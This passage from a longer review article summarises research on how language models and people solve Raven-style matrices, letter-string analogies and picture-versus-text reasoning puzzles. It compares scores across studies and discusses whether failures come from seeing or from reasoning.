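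Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the boxes, while models struggle to work with information they already have. The main evidence is that GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the harder pictures came with text, although the text added no information. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.62 to 0.48, and Grok 4.1 Fast's barely changed.

The types of error suggest that models failed for different reasons. On the harder pictures, Grok 4.1 Fast named a nonexistent box on about 100 of its 144 guesses. It scored 0.98 on the harder text version, so it could keep track of the boxes but could not locate them in a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always named a real box, but about 45% of its guesses were tracking errors, mostly returns to boxes with no tokens left to find. It made only two such errors in 82 guesses on the harder text version, where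 it also scored 0.98. Its tracking errors therefore appeared mainly when it had to read the boxes' positions from a picture.

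## Can language models solve Raven-style matrices written as text?

Since GPT-3 in late 2022, language models have solved ordinary Raven-style matrices in text form at least as well as university students. Researchers disagree about what this shows, because changes to the puzzles that barely affected people made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fail far more often. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 do much better, and the best solve some altered puzzles that GPT-4 could not.

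### GPT-3 and the digit matrices

Webb and colleagues built most of their digit matrices from three of the rules in Raven's test: constant rules, progressions and distributions of three. The rules could run along rows or down columns. The rest were logic problems, in which the digits in two cells determine those in the third. Here is a problem from the study with two rules:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
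|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 1 | 8 9 | 6 3 |
| Row 2 | 6 9 | 7 3 | 5 1 |
| Row 3 | 5 3 | 6 1 | ? |

The left digits go down by one from row to row, so those in the last column are 6, 5 and 4. The right digits in each row are 1, 3 and 9, and the bottom row is missing the 9, so the answer is 4 9. In one type of logic problem, the third cell contains the digits that appear in only one of the first two. If a row begins with 4 1 and 1 3, it ends with 4 3, because the 1 is in both cells and is left out.

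The researchers gave GPT-3 the text of each matrix up to the opening bracket of the ninth cell and let it continue. GPT-3 attempted 40 problems of each type, across 32 types. For comparison, 40 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) attempted one problem of each type for course credit. The researchers excluded three more students who got almost every answer wrong in an apparently random way. GPT-3 scored 80% overall and the students just under 60%, according to Ober's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, UCLA's announcement of the study.

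Webb and colleagues report the effect of each kind of difficulty as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so 90% correct means odds of 9. An odds ratio of 0.41 reduces those odds to 3.69, or 79% correct. The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation for an imaginary solver who starts at 90%.

| What makes the problem harder | Odds ratio, students | Odds ratio, GPT-3 | 90% becomes, students | 90% becomes, GPT-3 |
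|---|---|---|---|---|
| A progression, in problems with two rules | 0.41 | 0.07 | 79% | 39% |
| Each additional kind of rule, in problems with three rules | 0.61 | 0.25 | 85% | 69% |
| Matching digits in different positions, in logic problems | 0.52 | 0.06 | 82% | 35% |

The features that made problems harder for the students also made them harder for GPT-3, but they lowered its accuracy much more. The researchers saw the shared difficulties as a sign of human-like reasoning. Across the 32 problem types, though, the correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was only 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation.

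The digit format may also change which rules people find hard. In Carpenter and colleagues' study of Raven's Advanced form, students made the fewest errors on progressions, but progressions made digit matrices harder. The two sets of problems are not directly comparable because the digit matrices follow the Standard form. Still, people can have similar average scores on digits and figures while finding different rules hard.

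In a second experiment, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and 47 new students the problems in order of difficulty, keeping GPT-3's earlier choices in its context window. Both did almost as well on problems with five rules as on problems with one, so both seem to have benefited from working up through simpler problems. The order also misled both on single progressions, which came straight after distributions of three and can differ from them by only one digit. Both did worse on these progressions than when the order was random.

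GPT-3 cannot have memorised the answers, because the researchers invented the digit matrix for this study, but it may have learned from similar text. A version of GPT-3 with extra training on computer code did well on digit matrices but scored close to chance on analogies between words. The researchers suggest that regular rows of digits resemble code.

Hu, Storks and colleagues (2023) used words instead of digits. In *In-Context Analogical Reasoning with Pre-Trained Language Models*, they described images from RAVEN, a large computer-generated set of Raven-style problems, and used the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to possible answers. In *I-RAVEN-X*, Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) call this the leading language-model method for such problems, but they could not use it because OpenAI had withdrawn that version of GPT-3 and the necessary probabilities were not available for its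 successors.

### Changes that people hardly notice

A model that has understood an abstract rule should be able to apply it to unfamiliar material. Critics tested this first with letter strings, which Webb and colleagues had also given to GPT-3. In a typical problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver must change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 57 students on these problems.

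Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, put the alphabet in a random order and printed the new order above each problem. If an invented alphabet began *r d k p w*, for example, *r d k* would change to *r d p*, and *d k p* to *d k w*. They reasoned that if GPT-3 could reason by analogy, it should do equally well with any alphabet. GPT-3 did much worse than people on all but one type of problem.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols instead of letters. They also made two new versions of the digit matrices. In one, the blank could be anywhere instead of always at the bottom right. In the other, symbols replaced the digits. They recruited 263 people, who each solved 14 letter strings, and 301 people, who each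 solved 10 matrices.

| Test | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest problems | 75% | 49% | 35% | 45% |
| Letter strings, three added complications | 26% | 16% | 8% | 20% |
| Digit matrices, original | 72% | – | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, blank moved | 77% | – | 48% | 48% |
| Matrices with symbols | 70% | – | 79% | 79% |

The letter-string scores are averages over ordinary and altered alphabets. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar. Harder problems added complications, such as doubling every letter or reversing the order. People also did badly on problems with three complications, whatever the alphabet, so those problems are little help in identifying what models lack.

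The models beat people on the original matrices, but by less than in the first study, because these participants scored about 12 points higher than the UCLA students. The models' scores fell by 33 points when the blank was moved. To check whether the models could tell where the blank was, Lewis and Mitchell asked them to locate it in a simple matrix, placing it in each of the nine positions in turn. GPT-4 was right all nine times and GPT-3.5 six times, so at least GPT-4 could interpret the layout.

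Lewis and Mitchell did not investigate what caused the drop. The original layout may let a model simply continue the text. Suppose every row of a matrix reads 5, 1, 9. When the text breaks off after the last "5, 1", an induction head can find an earlier "5, 1" and copy the 9 that follows. Copying does not work for every matrix. If the rows are 6 2 4, 2 4 6 and 4 6 ?, the missing digit is 2, but the only earlier "4, 6" is followed by a 4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must therefore have had other methods too, and those may also have worked best when the answer came at the end.

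Using symbols made little difference to average scores. The comparison slightly favours the symbol version, which left out progressions because symbols have no natural order. When Lewis and Mitchell compared the same types of problem, the models did slightly worse with symbols on logic problems, and people did worse with symbols on problems with three rules.

### Counting or analogy?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025). They argued that altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

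Without being told to, this version used code to look up the letters' positions. In one problem, the code gave positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 for the first string and 12, 13, 14 and 17 for the second. The model identified the change as a two-place shift of the last letter and applied it to the new string. Overall, it did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

The table shows how many problems of each type GPT-4 solved with code, calculated from the researchers' counts of errors. Letters were either next to each other in the invented alphabet or two places apart.

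| Change to find and apply | Correct out of 10, one place apart | Correct out of 10, two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| Add the next letter | 10 | 1 |
| Move the last letter forward | 10 | 9 |
| Move the first letter back | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Replace a letter that breaks the sequence | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

Counting explains some of these failures. GPT-4 got nine of the ten harder "add the next letter" problems wrong because it assumed the gap between letters was one place instead of using code to measure it. On the tenth, it measured the gap and answered correctly.

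GPT-4 failed all 20 problems with a letter that broke the sequence, and counting does not explain these failures. Webb and colleagues point out that 16 of the answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. If *a b c w e* becomes *a b c d e*, for instance, the rule could be "replace the fourth letter with *d*" instead of "repair the alphabet". Across all types of problem, 46% of GPT-4's errors followed such an alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Most of these answers show a more literal reading of the example than the researchers intended.

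Lewis and Mitchell disagree that the problems require counting. To find the letter after *p*, a solver can look for *p* in the printed alphabet and read the next letter, without knowing that *p* is the 21st. Their checks support this. When asked directly about an altered alphabet, GPT-4 always gave the correct next letter and gave the correct previous letter at least 97% of the time. Moving the last letter forward one place needs the same lookup, once the solver has recognised the rule.

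Another weakness of the experiment with code is that the ordinary GPT-4 was told to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well. The improvement could therefore come from the written reasoning, the code or both. Separating their effects would take a third condition in which GPT-4 could reason in writing but not run code.

The reply covers only letter strings. Poor counting probably doesn't explain the trouble with the moved blank, since each row and column has just three cells and GPT-4 could say where the blank was. Poor counting also cannot explain a result from a third test by Lewis and Mitchell, in which the task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to another story. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in both cases.

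Lewis and Mitchell think that the models relied too much on similarity to their training data. This explains the results on altered alphabets well, because the ordinary alphabet is so common in text, but it explains the results on symbol matrices less well. GPT-4 solved symbol matrices almost as often as digit matrices, and it had probably seen no more of them in training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to have found some abstract rules and applied them to new symbols, but they depended on a familiar order or layout.

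Newer models have produced different results on letter-string problems. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, November 2026) tested five current models on the shuffled-alphabet problems from the reply, with 600 problems at each spacing.

| Model | One place apart | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
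| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |
| People, from the reply by Webb and colleagues | – | 52% |

GPT-5.4 got at least 93% right on every type of problem, including those with a letter that broke the sequence. With low reasoning effort, it still scored 89% when letters were one place apart. Long and colleagues do not mention using a code tool. An unfamiliar alphabet is therefore no longer a general obstacle for the best models, whatever caused the earlier failures.

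This is not yet true of every recent model. When letters were two places apart, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of the broken sequences and GLM-5.3 only 7%. Comparing the scores with people's also requires some caution, because the researchers used only one shuffled alphabet and the problems had been public for more than two years, so some models may have trained on them. Several rules can fit the same example, so part of GPT-5.4's lead over people may come from choosing the researchers' preferred rule more consistently.

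### Longer rows and larger numbers

Camposampiero and colleagues made the matrices bigger instead of changing the layout. They started from I-RAVEN, a corrected version of RAVEN. In RAVEN, each wrong option differed from the right one in a single feature, so a solver could find the answer without looking at the matrix, by picking the most common value of each feature among the options. I-RAVEN balances the options to prevent this.

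Each cell in the text version contains three numbers, for the shape, size and colour of a figure. I-RAVEN-X extends the rows from three cells to ten and lets the numbers go up to 1,000. This makes arithmetic rules especially hard, because a number in the last cell can be the sum of the corresponding numbers in the previous nine cells, rather than the previous two.

The table gives two scores. The first is the percentage of problems for which the model picked the right option out of eight. The second is the percentage it got right of the features that follow an arithmetic rule.

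| Model | 3 columns, values to 10: problems | 3 columns: arithmetic | 10 columns, values to 1,000: problems | 10 columns: arithmetic | Average tokens written, 10 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 21 prompts | 85.0% | 45.0% | 74.2% | 0.4% | 21 |
| GPT-4, 21 prompts | 93.2% | 73.6% | 76.6% | 8.4% | 21 |
| GPT-4, 7 prompts | 74.8% | 27.2% | 74.0% | 1.1% | 21 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 86.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 60.8% | 7,209 |
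| o3-mini, high effort | 92.6% | 86.1% | 80.6% | 60.1% | 19,449 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.6% | 74.8% | 82.8% | 65.8% | 5,505 |

GPT-4 and Llama 3 answered each problem several times, and a majority vote determined the final answer. When given 21 prompts, they also answered a separate question for each feature. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, both from 2025, needed only one prompt.

On the larger matrices, GPT-4's accuracy on arithmetic rules fell to 8.4% or lower, while DeepSeek R1's was 65.8%. Part of this gap comes from the answer format. The reasoning models saw eight options, and in the examples that Camposampiero and colleagues print, each feature has only two possible values among those options, so a guess at a feature's value would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama 3 appear to have produced the numbers without seeing any options, so a guess would almost never be right.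 If DeepSeek R1 guessed whenever it could not work out a sum, it worked out only about a third of the sums.

The format also explains how GPT-4 could pick the right option 76.6% of the time with so little success at arithmetic. Size and colour each have a one-in-four chance of following an arithmetic rule, and shape never does. Suppose a solver finds every other kind of rule but has to guess between two values whenever the rule is arithmetic. The solver's expected score is

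(3/4)² + 2 × (1/4) × (3/4) × (1/2) + (1/4)² × (1/2)² = 0.766

or 76.6%. The three terms cover problems with no arithmetic rule, one and two. GPT-4's score is what one would expect from a model that handled the other rules well, even in rows of ten, and could hardly do the sums. On whole problems, DeepSeek R1 was only about six points ahead.

GPT-4 may have recognised the arithmetic rules despite its low scores. It wrote about 21 tokens per answer, which left no room to add nine numbers step by step. Few people could reliably do such sums in their heads. Like counting in the letter strings, these problems require both finding a rule and calculating with it. Written reasoning helps with the calculation and perhaps with finding the rule.

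### Distractors and uncertain values

A person looking at a picture has to decide which features matter and may be unsure about details such as the exact shade of a figure. Camposampiero and colleagues imitated both difficulties in text. They added up to ten random numbers, unrelated to the puzzle's rules, to each cell. They also replaced each exact number with three neighbouring ones and their probabilities. Instead of 917, a cell might contain 916 with a probability of 0.21, 917 with 0.53 and 918 with 0.26.

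| Version of the ten-column matrices | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values, no distractors | 81.0% | 82.8% |
| Ten distractors in each cell | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Uncertain values | 75.6% | 63.0% |
| Ten distractors and uncertain values | 17.0% | 23.2% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Each change alone lowered accuracy moderately, but together they brought both models close to chance. In principle, uncertainty need not make these problems much harder. The true value always had a probability above one half, so a solver could keep the most likely number and ignore its neighbours. That would leave only the distractors to deal with, and both models had handled those fairly well.

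The length of the problems may be part of the reason. With both changes, the 29 given cells contain 377 features, each with three possible values, or 1,131 numbers before counting the probabilities. o3-mini wrote about 18,500 tokens on average, with a limit of 25,000, and the researchers counted a missing answer as a choice of the first option, so some of its errors could be unfinished attempts. This explanation is less likely for DeepSeek R1, which averaged only about 7,100 tokens. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of patterns in such complicated prompts or have more general difficulty reasoning about several uncertain quantities at once. Their experiment does not separate these explanations.

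These results are for models from early 2025, and scores on a related test, ARC-AGI-2, have risen very quickly since then. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle needs a different rule, whereas Raven-style matrices reuse a small set. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes that figure in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

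At the time of the 3% score, the smaller o3-mini was already solving about 80% of the ten-column matrices, so success with matrices was little evidence that a model could find unfamiliar rules. The score of 95.8% now makes it hard to argue that language models can find only the few rules that matrix tests use.

### How do models find the rules?

Scores alone cannot show whether a model represents an abstract rule or reaches the answer in some other way. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations inside the models and identified attention heads that support two steps. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition During Abstract Reasoning*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) describe these steps as symbol abstraction and induction over abstract sequences.

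In the sequence "lamp, fork, lamp; tree, coin, ?", the answer is "tree" because the third word in each group repeats the first. An ordinary induction head cannot find it, since "tree, coin" has not appeared before. The model first has to represent the words by their roles, so that "lamp, fork, lamp" becomes A, B, A. It can then predict that the second group also ends in A, but it has to turn that A back into "tree" to answer.

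This resembles how a person might describe the solution. It is more direct evidence of abstraction than a high score because it shows that models can learn processing steps that work on roles instead of particular words. These steps can only be part of the explanation, since a matrix with several rules also requires the solver to separate features and track which ones are finished.

Pinier and colleagues compared models with people by measuring brain activity. Twenty-five people saw rows of eight icons with the last one missing and chose it from four options. The rows followed eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC and ABCDDCBA. Eight open models got the same problems with words instead of icons. People averaged 83% and the models 41%, although the three largest models scored between 75% and 82%.

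The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people looked at the icons. They calculated how different the recordings were for each of the 28 possible pairs of patterns, and did the same for the activity inside each model. For electrodes at the front of the head, the human and model differences correlated at 0.61 on average across the models. To see whether this could be chance, the researchers tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the pattern labels to the human data, and about 1% gave an equally strong match. The correlation was 0.02 for recordings of people at rest before each problem.

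Patterns that were similar for the models therefore tended to be similar in the brain recordings too. This match may have little to do with reasoning, because both brains and models could be responding partly to the number of different icons in a pattern, which ranges from two to five. How long people looked at each icon also varied with the pattern and could have affected the recordings. The match was much weaker for individual people, with an average correlation of 0.19, because their recordings differed considerably.

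The match also did not depend on solving the problems. All eight models showed a positive correlation when the researchers averaged over the whole head, including Phi-4, which answered only 32% correctly. The two most accurate models did not have the highest correlations. The recordings suggest that people and models organise these patterns in partly similar ways, but a model can share that organisation and still fail to work out what comes next.

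## Are matrix puzzles harder for models as pictures than as text?

Ten language models from 2025 did worse on matrix puzzles shown as pictures than on puzzles written as text. The best model solved 49% of the picture puzzles, while people solved 81% on average. But the picture and text sets contained different puzzles, so the results don't show how much harder the same puzzle is for a model as a picture than as text. Experiments that separate seeing from reasoning show that some models have more trouble with seeing and others with reasoning.

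### Pictures and strings in NeuroCognition

Haznitrama and colleagues included matrices in their test set, NeuroCognition, along with the card-sorting and box tests. They took 140 pictures from RAVEN, 20 for each of seven layouts, and put each matrix and its eight options into a single image. For the text version, a program generated 200 matrices of short strings, with one rule for the rows and another for the columns. Here is an easy puzzle in the same style:

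| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | kt | mwas | pfoecz |
| Row 2 | 72 | 9016 | 385140 |
| Row 3 | RB | HXQE | ? |

Each row uses one kind of character, and the strings get two characters longer from left to right, so any six capital letters would be correct. The real puzzles were harder. In one, the number of capital vowels went from two to three to four down each column, but Gemini 3 Pro looked for a pattern in the lengths of the strings.

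The next table gives the results for the pictures. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Model | All 140 pictures | One figure per cell | Grid of nine positions in each cell | Two figures side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49% | 55% | 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 55% | 65% | 25% |
| GLM 4.6V | 36% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 28% | 25% | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 35% | 10% | 20% |
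| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 15% | 45% | 10% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| GLM 4.5V | 13% | 15% | 5% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10% | 15% | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 5% | 10% | 10% |

Each layout had only 20 pictures, so differences of up to about 30 points between layouts could be due to chance. Still, crowded cells don't seem to be the main difficulty, because the two best models did at least as well on grids of nine positions as on single figures. The scores were low even though RAVEN's flawed answer options, which can give away the answer, could only have raised them.

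Across the ten models, the advantage for text was too large to put down to chance (p = 0.010). Haznitrama and colleagues give exact text scores for three of them:

| Test-taker | Pictures, eight options | Text, eight options | Text, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22% | 56% | 39% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 10% | 69% | 56% |
| People | 81% | 43% | 44% |

The human scores come from different groups. The 81% comes from the RAVEN paper. Nine adults aged 18 to 31 took the text version, with 15 puzzles in each answer format. They could take notes and rated the mental effort at 6.5 out of 7. Because so few people took it, only Grok 4 Fast's 69% is clearly above the human average.

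### Do the two versions measure the same ability?

Haznitrama and colleagues assume that both versions measure fluid reasoning. They also argue that because people found the text version harder, the models' trouble with pictures must come from the models and not from the test. This is a good argument against the idea that the pictures are simply harder puzzles, but it doesn't show that the two versions measure the same thing.

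One difference is that the rules for RAVEN's pictures involve features such as shape, size and shade, while the rules for the strings involve vowels, alphabetical order or whether a count is even. People may have scored low on the strings because checking such properties is slow and error-prone, even for someone who reasons well. If so, the text version measures careful checking as well as fluid reasoning.

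The two versions also rank some models differently. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast both took the matrices with reasoning turned off. Grok scored 13 points higher on text with answer options and 17 points higher without them, but Claude scored 12 points higher on pictures. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one version must depend on something besides a shared reasoning ability.

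Some evidence suggests that the picture version measures abstract reasoning. Among the six models with scores on both tests, picture scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, the test of unfamiliar grid puzzles. They had almost no correlation (0.09) with an average of 11 general benchmarks. But six models is a very small sample, and one of them, Gemini 3 Pro, scored far above the rest on ARC-AGI-2. Without it, the correlation with ARC-AGI-2 falls to about 0.65.

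A better test would give the same people the same puzzles as pictures and as text. This would show how much the medium matters and whether people who do well on one version also do well on the other. Webb and colleagues came closer to this with their digit matrices, which people found about as hard as picture puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have to validate a test again before using it on a new population, and that their own tests still need to be validated for language models.

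### Answer format and written reasoning

Removing the eight answer options lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score on the strings by 17.5 percentage points and Grok 4 Fast's by 13.5, but raised GPT-5's by 6.5, which could be chance. People averaged about the same in both formats, though some did better with options and others without. All the people tested preferred having options.

A program accepted any free answer that followed the rules, so a model's answer could also be partly right. In one puzzle, the answer needed five lowercase vowels and four capital letters. GPT-5 inferred that the answer needed six vowels and gave "aeiOuEsTH", which has the right number of capitals but only four lowercase vowels.

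The researchers also turned reasoning off in four models. This considerably improved their scores on text with options (p = 0.021) and had no consistent effect on free answers or pictures. Haznitrama and colleagues suggest that long reasoning gives the wrong options more chances to mislead a model. Some models may instead have run out of space before answering, which the researchers report for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast. An unfinished answer is always wrong, while a guess is right one time in eight. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at finding rules. The researchers also couldn't turn reasoning off completely in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they told it to answer immediately.

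Hints about the kinds of rule to look for made no significant difference in any format. The researchers conclude that the models struggle with abstract reasoning, not with knowing what to look for. With pictures, the hints may also have failed because the models misread the images, since a hint about size doesn't help a model that misjudges sizes.

### How to separate seeing from reasoning

A model that reasons perfectly could still score badly on picture puzzles if it misreads even a small share of the features. Suppose a matrix has eight visible cells and eight options, each containing one figure with a shape, a size and a shade. The solver has to read 48 features. A model that reads each feature correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of them right in only 0.97⁴⁸, or 23%, of puzzles, though not every misreading changes the answer.

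Haznitrama and colleagues found that models, when explaining their answers, invented visual details and overlooked simple rules in favour of elaborate ones. The researchers do not say how often each happened on the matrices, and a written explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Ahrabian, Sourati and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to separate seeing from reasoning in *The Curious Case of Nonverbal Abstract Reasoning with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, using 50 puzzles from the internet. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, chose the right option for 36% of the puzzles, but it gave both the right option and a correct explanation for only 26%. For another 16%, it reasoned correctly but chose the wrong option. The researchers then tested reasoning with written descriptions of the puzzles, and seeing with 20 questions about details such as shape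 and orientation. The open models did poorly on both tests. Because the tests were scored separately, the results couldn't show which weakness caused more of a model's errors on the original puzzles.

Researchers can test whether seeing or reasoning is the bigger problem for a model by correcting one at a time. The model first describes each picture and solves the puzzle from its own descriptions. The researchers then have it solve the puzzle again from correct descriptions. In a separate test, they give the model's original descriptions to a program that always reasons correctly. The correction that raises the score more shows which ability was the bigger problem.

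Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima did this in *What Makes a Gavagai?* (November 2026) with sixteen open models that accept images. Their task was learning a concept from examples, not solving matrices. A model is given one animal that belongs to an unnamed category and one to five that don't, and has to decide whether new animals belong. The animals differ in shape, skin texture and markings, and just one of these attributes defines the category. For example, if a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes belongs but a pig with the same wool and stripes doesn't, the category must be horses, because the two animals differ only in shape.

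The score is the average of the percentage of members that the model accepts and the percentage of non-members that it rejects. A model that always says no would therefore score 50%. The table shows six of the sixteen models.

| Model | Original pictures | Own descriptions | Seeing repaired | Reasoning repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56% | 57% | 61% | 79% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 66% | 71% | 78% | 83% |
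| Gemma 4 12B | 61% | 54% | 55% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67% | 72% | 85% | 79% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 52% | 54% | 82% | 65% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 62% | 68% | 96% | 72% |

Repairing a model's reasoning helped more than repairing its perception in nine models, and less in seven. Reasoning was the bigger problem for every Qwen3-VL model, while perception was the bigger problem for every InternVL3.5 model except the smallest. InternVL3.5 14B, for example, recognised the animal's shape 94% of the time but its texture only 39%.

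Ogata and colleagues also used another measure, which made reasoning look worse. They calculated

cost of reasoning = score with true descriptions and the rule − score with true descriptions

cost of seeing = score with true descriptions − score with own descriptions

For InternVL3.5 38B, these scores were 100%, 96% and 68%, so it lost 4 points to errors in reasoning and 28 to errors in seeing. By this measure, twelve models instead of nine lost more points to reasoning than to seeing. But the measure understates the effect of errors in seeing for models that reason poorly, because true descriptions hardly help a model that can't reason from them. The two repairs give a fairer comparison.

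Comparing results from pictures and descriptions has limits too. Text can be a harder format for some models, and Gemma 4 12B did worse with true descriptions than with the original pictures. A model may also see an animal differently when describing it than when deciding whether it belongs. One finding avoids both problems. Ten of the sixteen models scored below 70% even with true descriptions, although nearly all could apply the rule almost perfectly once told what it was. Seeing the pictures more accurately would not be enough for those ten to do well.

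The models' main difficulty was combining evidence. In some problems, a single non-member ruled out both irrelevant attributes. In others, each non-member ruled out only one attribute, so the model had to combine at least two non-members. Given correct descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 95% on the first kind and 72% on the second. The models had to answer in one word, so these scores measure reasoning without written steps. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on the original pictures gave mixed results, while splitting the task into separate steps usually helped.

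None of these studies corrected models' errors in seeing and in reasoning separately on matrix puzzles, but results from different studies allow a rough comparison. GPT-4 and o3-mini solved about 75% or more of the three-column puzzles that Camposampiero and colleagues wrote as lists of numbers, with one figure per cell. GPT-5, a later model from the same company, solved only 25% of the RAVEN pictures with one figure per cell. GPT-5 can likely find the rules that these older models found, so most of its errors probably came from misreading the pictures.

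GPT-5 may still be able to recognise simple shapes, since it sorted cards from pictures about as well as people did. But matrices can depend on finer distinctions, such as slight differences in size or shade, which the lists of numbers made explicit.

### Are picture tests unfair to language models?

Psychologists use figures to keep other abilities out of the score, because nearly everyone with normal sight can see them easily, whatever their language or schooling. For a model trained mainly on text, figures may instead turn a reasoning test into a vision test, and a low score could reflect trouble seeing the figures rather than poor reasoning. On this view, a fair test would use text, and fluid reasoning doesn't require pictures. For example, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) argue in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that proofs in bare logical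 notation require such reasoning because learned facts are of little help.

The reply is that people don't need this allowance. They solve most RAVEN pictures, and in the box test of Haznitrama and colleagues they did about equally well with pictures and text. Deciding what to look at is also part of solving a visual problem, and a written description does some of this for the model. The objection is even weaker for models designed to accept images, such as Qwen3-VL-235B, which still got half of the pictures wrong.

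Which side is right depends on what the score is supposed to show. A low picture score is poor evidence that a model can't find abstract rules unless the tester has checked that the model saw the figures correctly. But a claim that a model can solve visual puzzles as well as a person should be judged by its picture score, even if its text score is high.

### How far has the gap closed?

In 2024, open models did about as well as guessing on RAVEN pictures. Ahrabian and colleagues tested more than 20 of them on a sample of 3,500 puzzles, and all that finished scored between 11.5% and 13.1%. Qwen-VL scored 11.7%, while its successor Qwen3-VL-235B scored 49% in NeuroCognition. The gap between the best open model and the human average therefore shrank from about 68 points to 32. However, the two studies used different samples and scoring methods, and the newer model could reason before answering.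 RAVEN has also been public since 2019, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles.

Developers have reason to provide such practice. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (Sule, Ince and colleagues, 2026) describes MaRs-VQA, a 2024 set of matrix pictures whose creators found that training on it did not damage a model's other abilities. The study itself tested models on 400 visual puzzles of several kinds, with the questions in Turkish inside the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 64%, GPT-5.2 solved 51%, and two small open models solved about 25%. On the easiest set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, close to the human average of 91% on the original version. On another set, it scored 46% and people scored 75%. The study has no condition that separates seeing from thinking, despite its title.

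Models did much worse on the eight tasks in *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026), which are based on classic tests such as mental rotation and paper folding. Thirty people averaged about 80%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 18 models, averaged 33%, and guessing would give 23%. People did worse as the problems got harder, but the models' scores hardly changed. Sinha and colleagues take this to mean that the models lack the basic mental operations altogether. But scores this close to guessing have little room to fall, so the flat pattern adds little evidence beyond the low averages.

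They also argue that models attend to the right place but can't reason about what is there. When a model answered correctly, it gave more attention to the correct option than to the others (0.24 against 0.16). When it answered wrongly, the two figures were almost equal (0.18 against 0.17), so the wrong answers don't show that the model had found the right place. Attention to an option also wouldn't show that the model had seen it accurately.

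None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 on matrix pictures. The closest evidence comes from the animal category task of Ogata and colleagues. When the prompt specified that the category depended on only one of shape, texture or markings, Gemini 4 Argon scored 90% and GPT-6.1 Terra 89%, while none of the sixteen open models scored above 67%. Without this information, the two leading models scored 75% and 71%. Some of that drop reflects an ambiguity in the task, because the examples alone don't rule out a category such as "striped horses". The leading models can evidently now read pictures and reason about them well enough for a task that most smaller models fail, so they would probably do better on matrix pictures than the models of 2025 did.

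## What does an IQ score mean when a model earns it?

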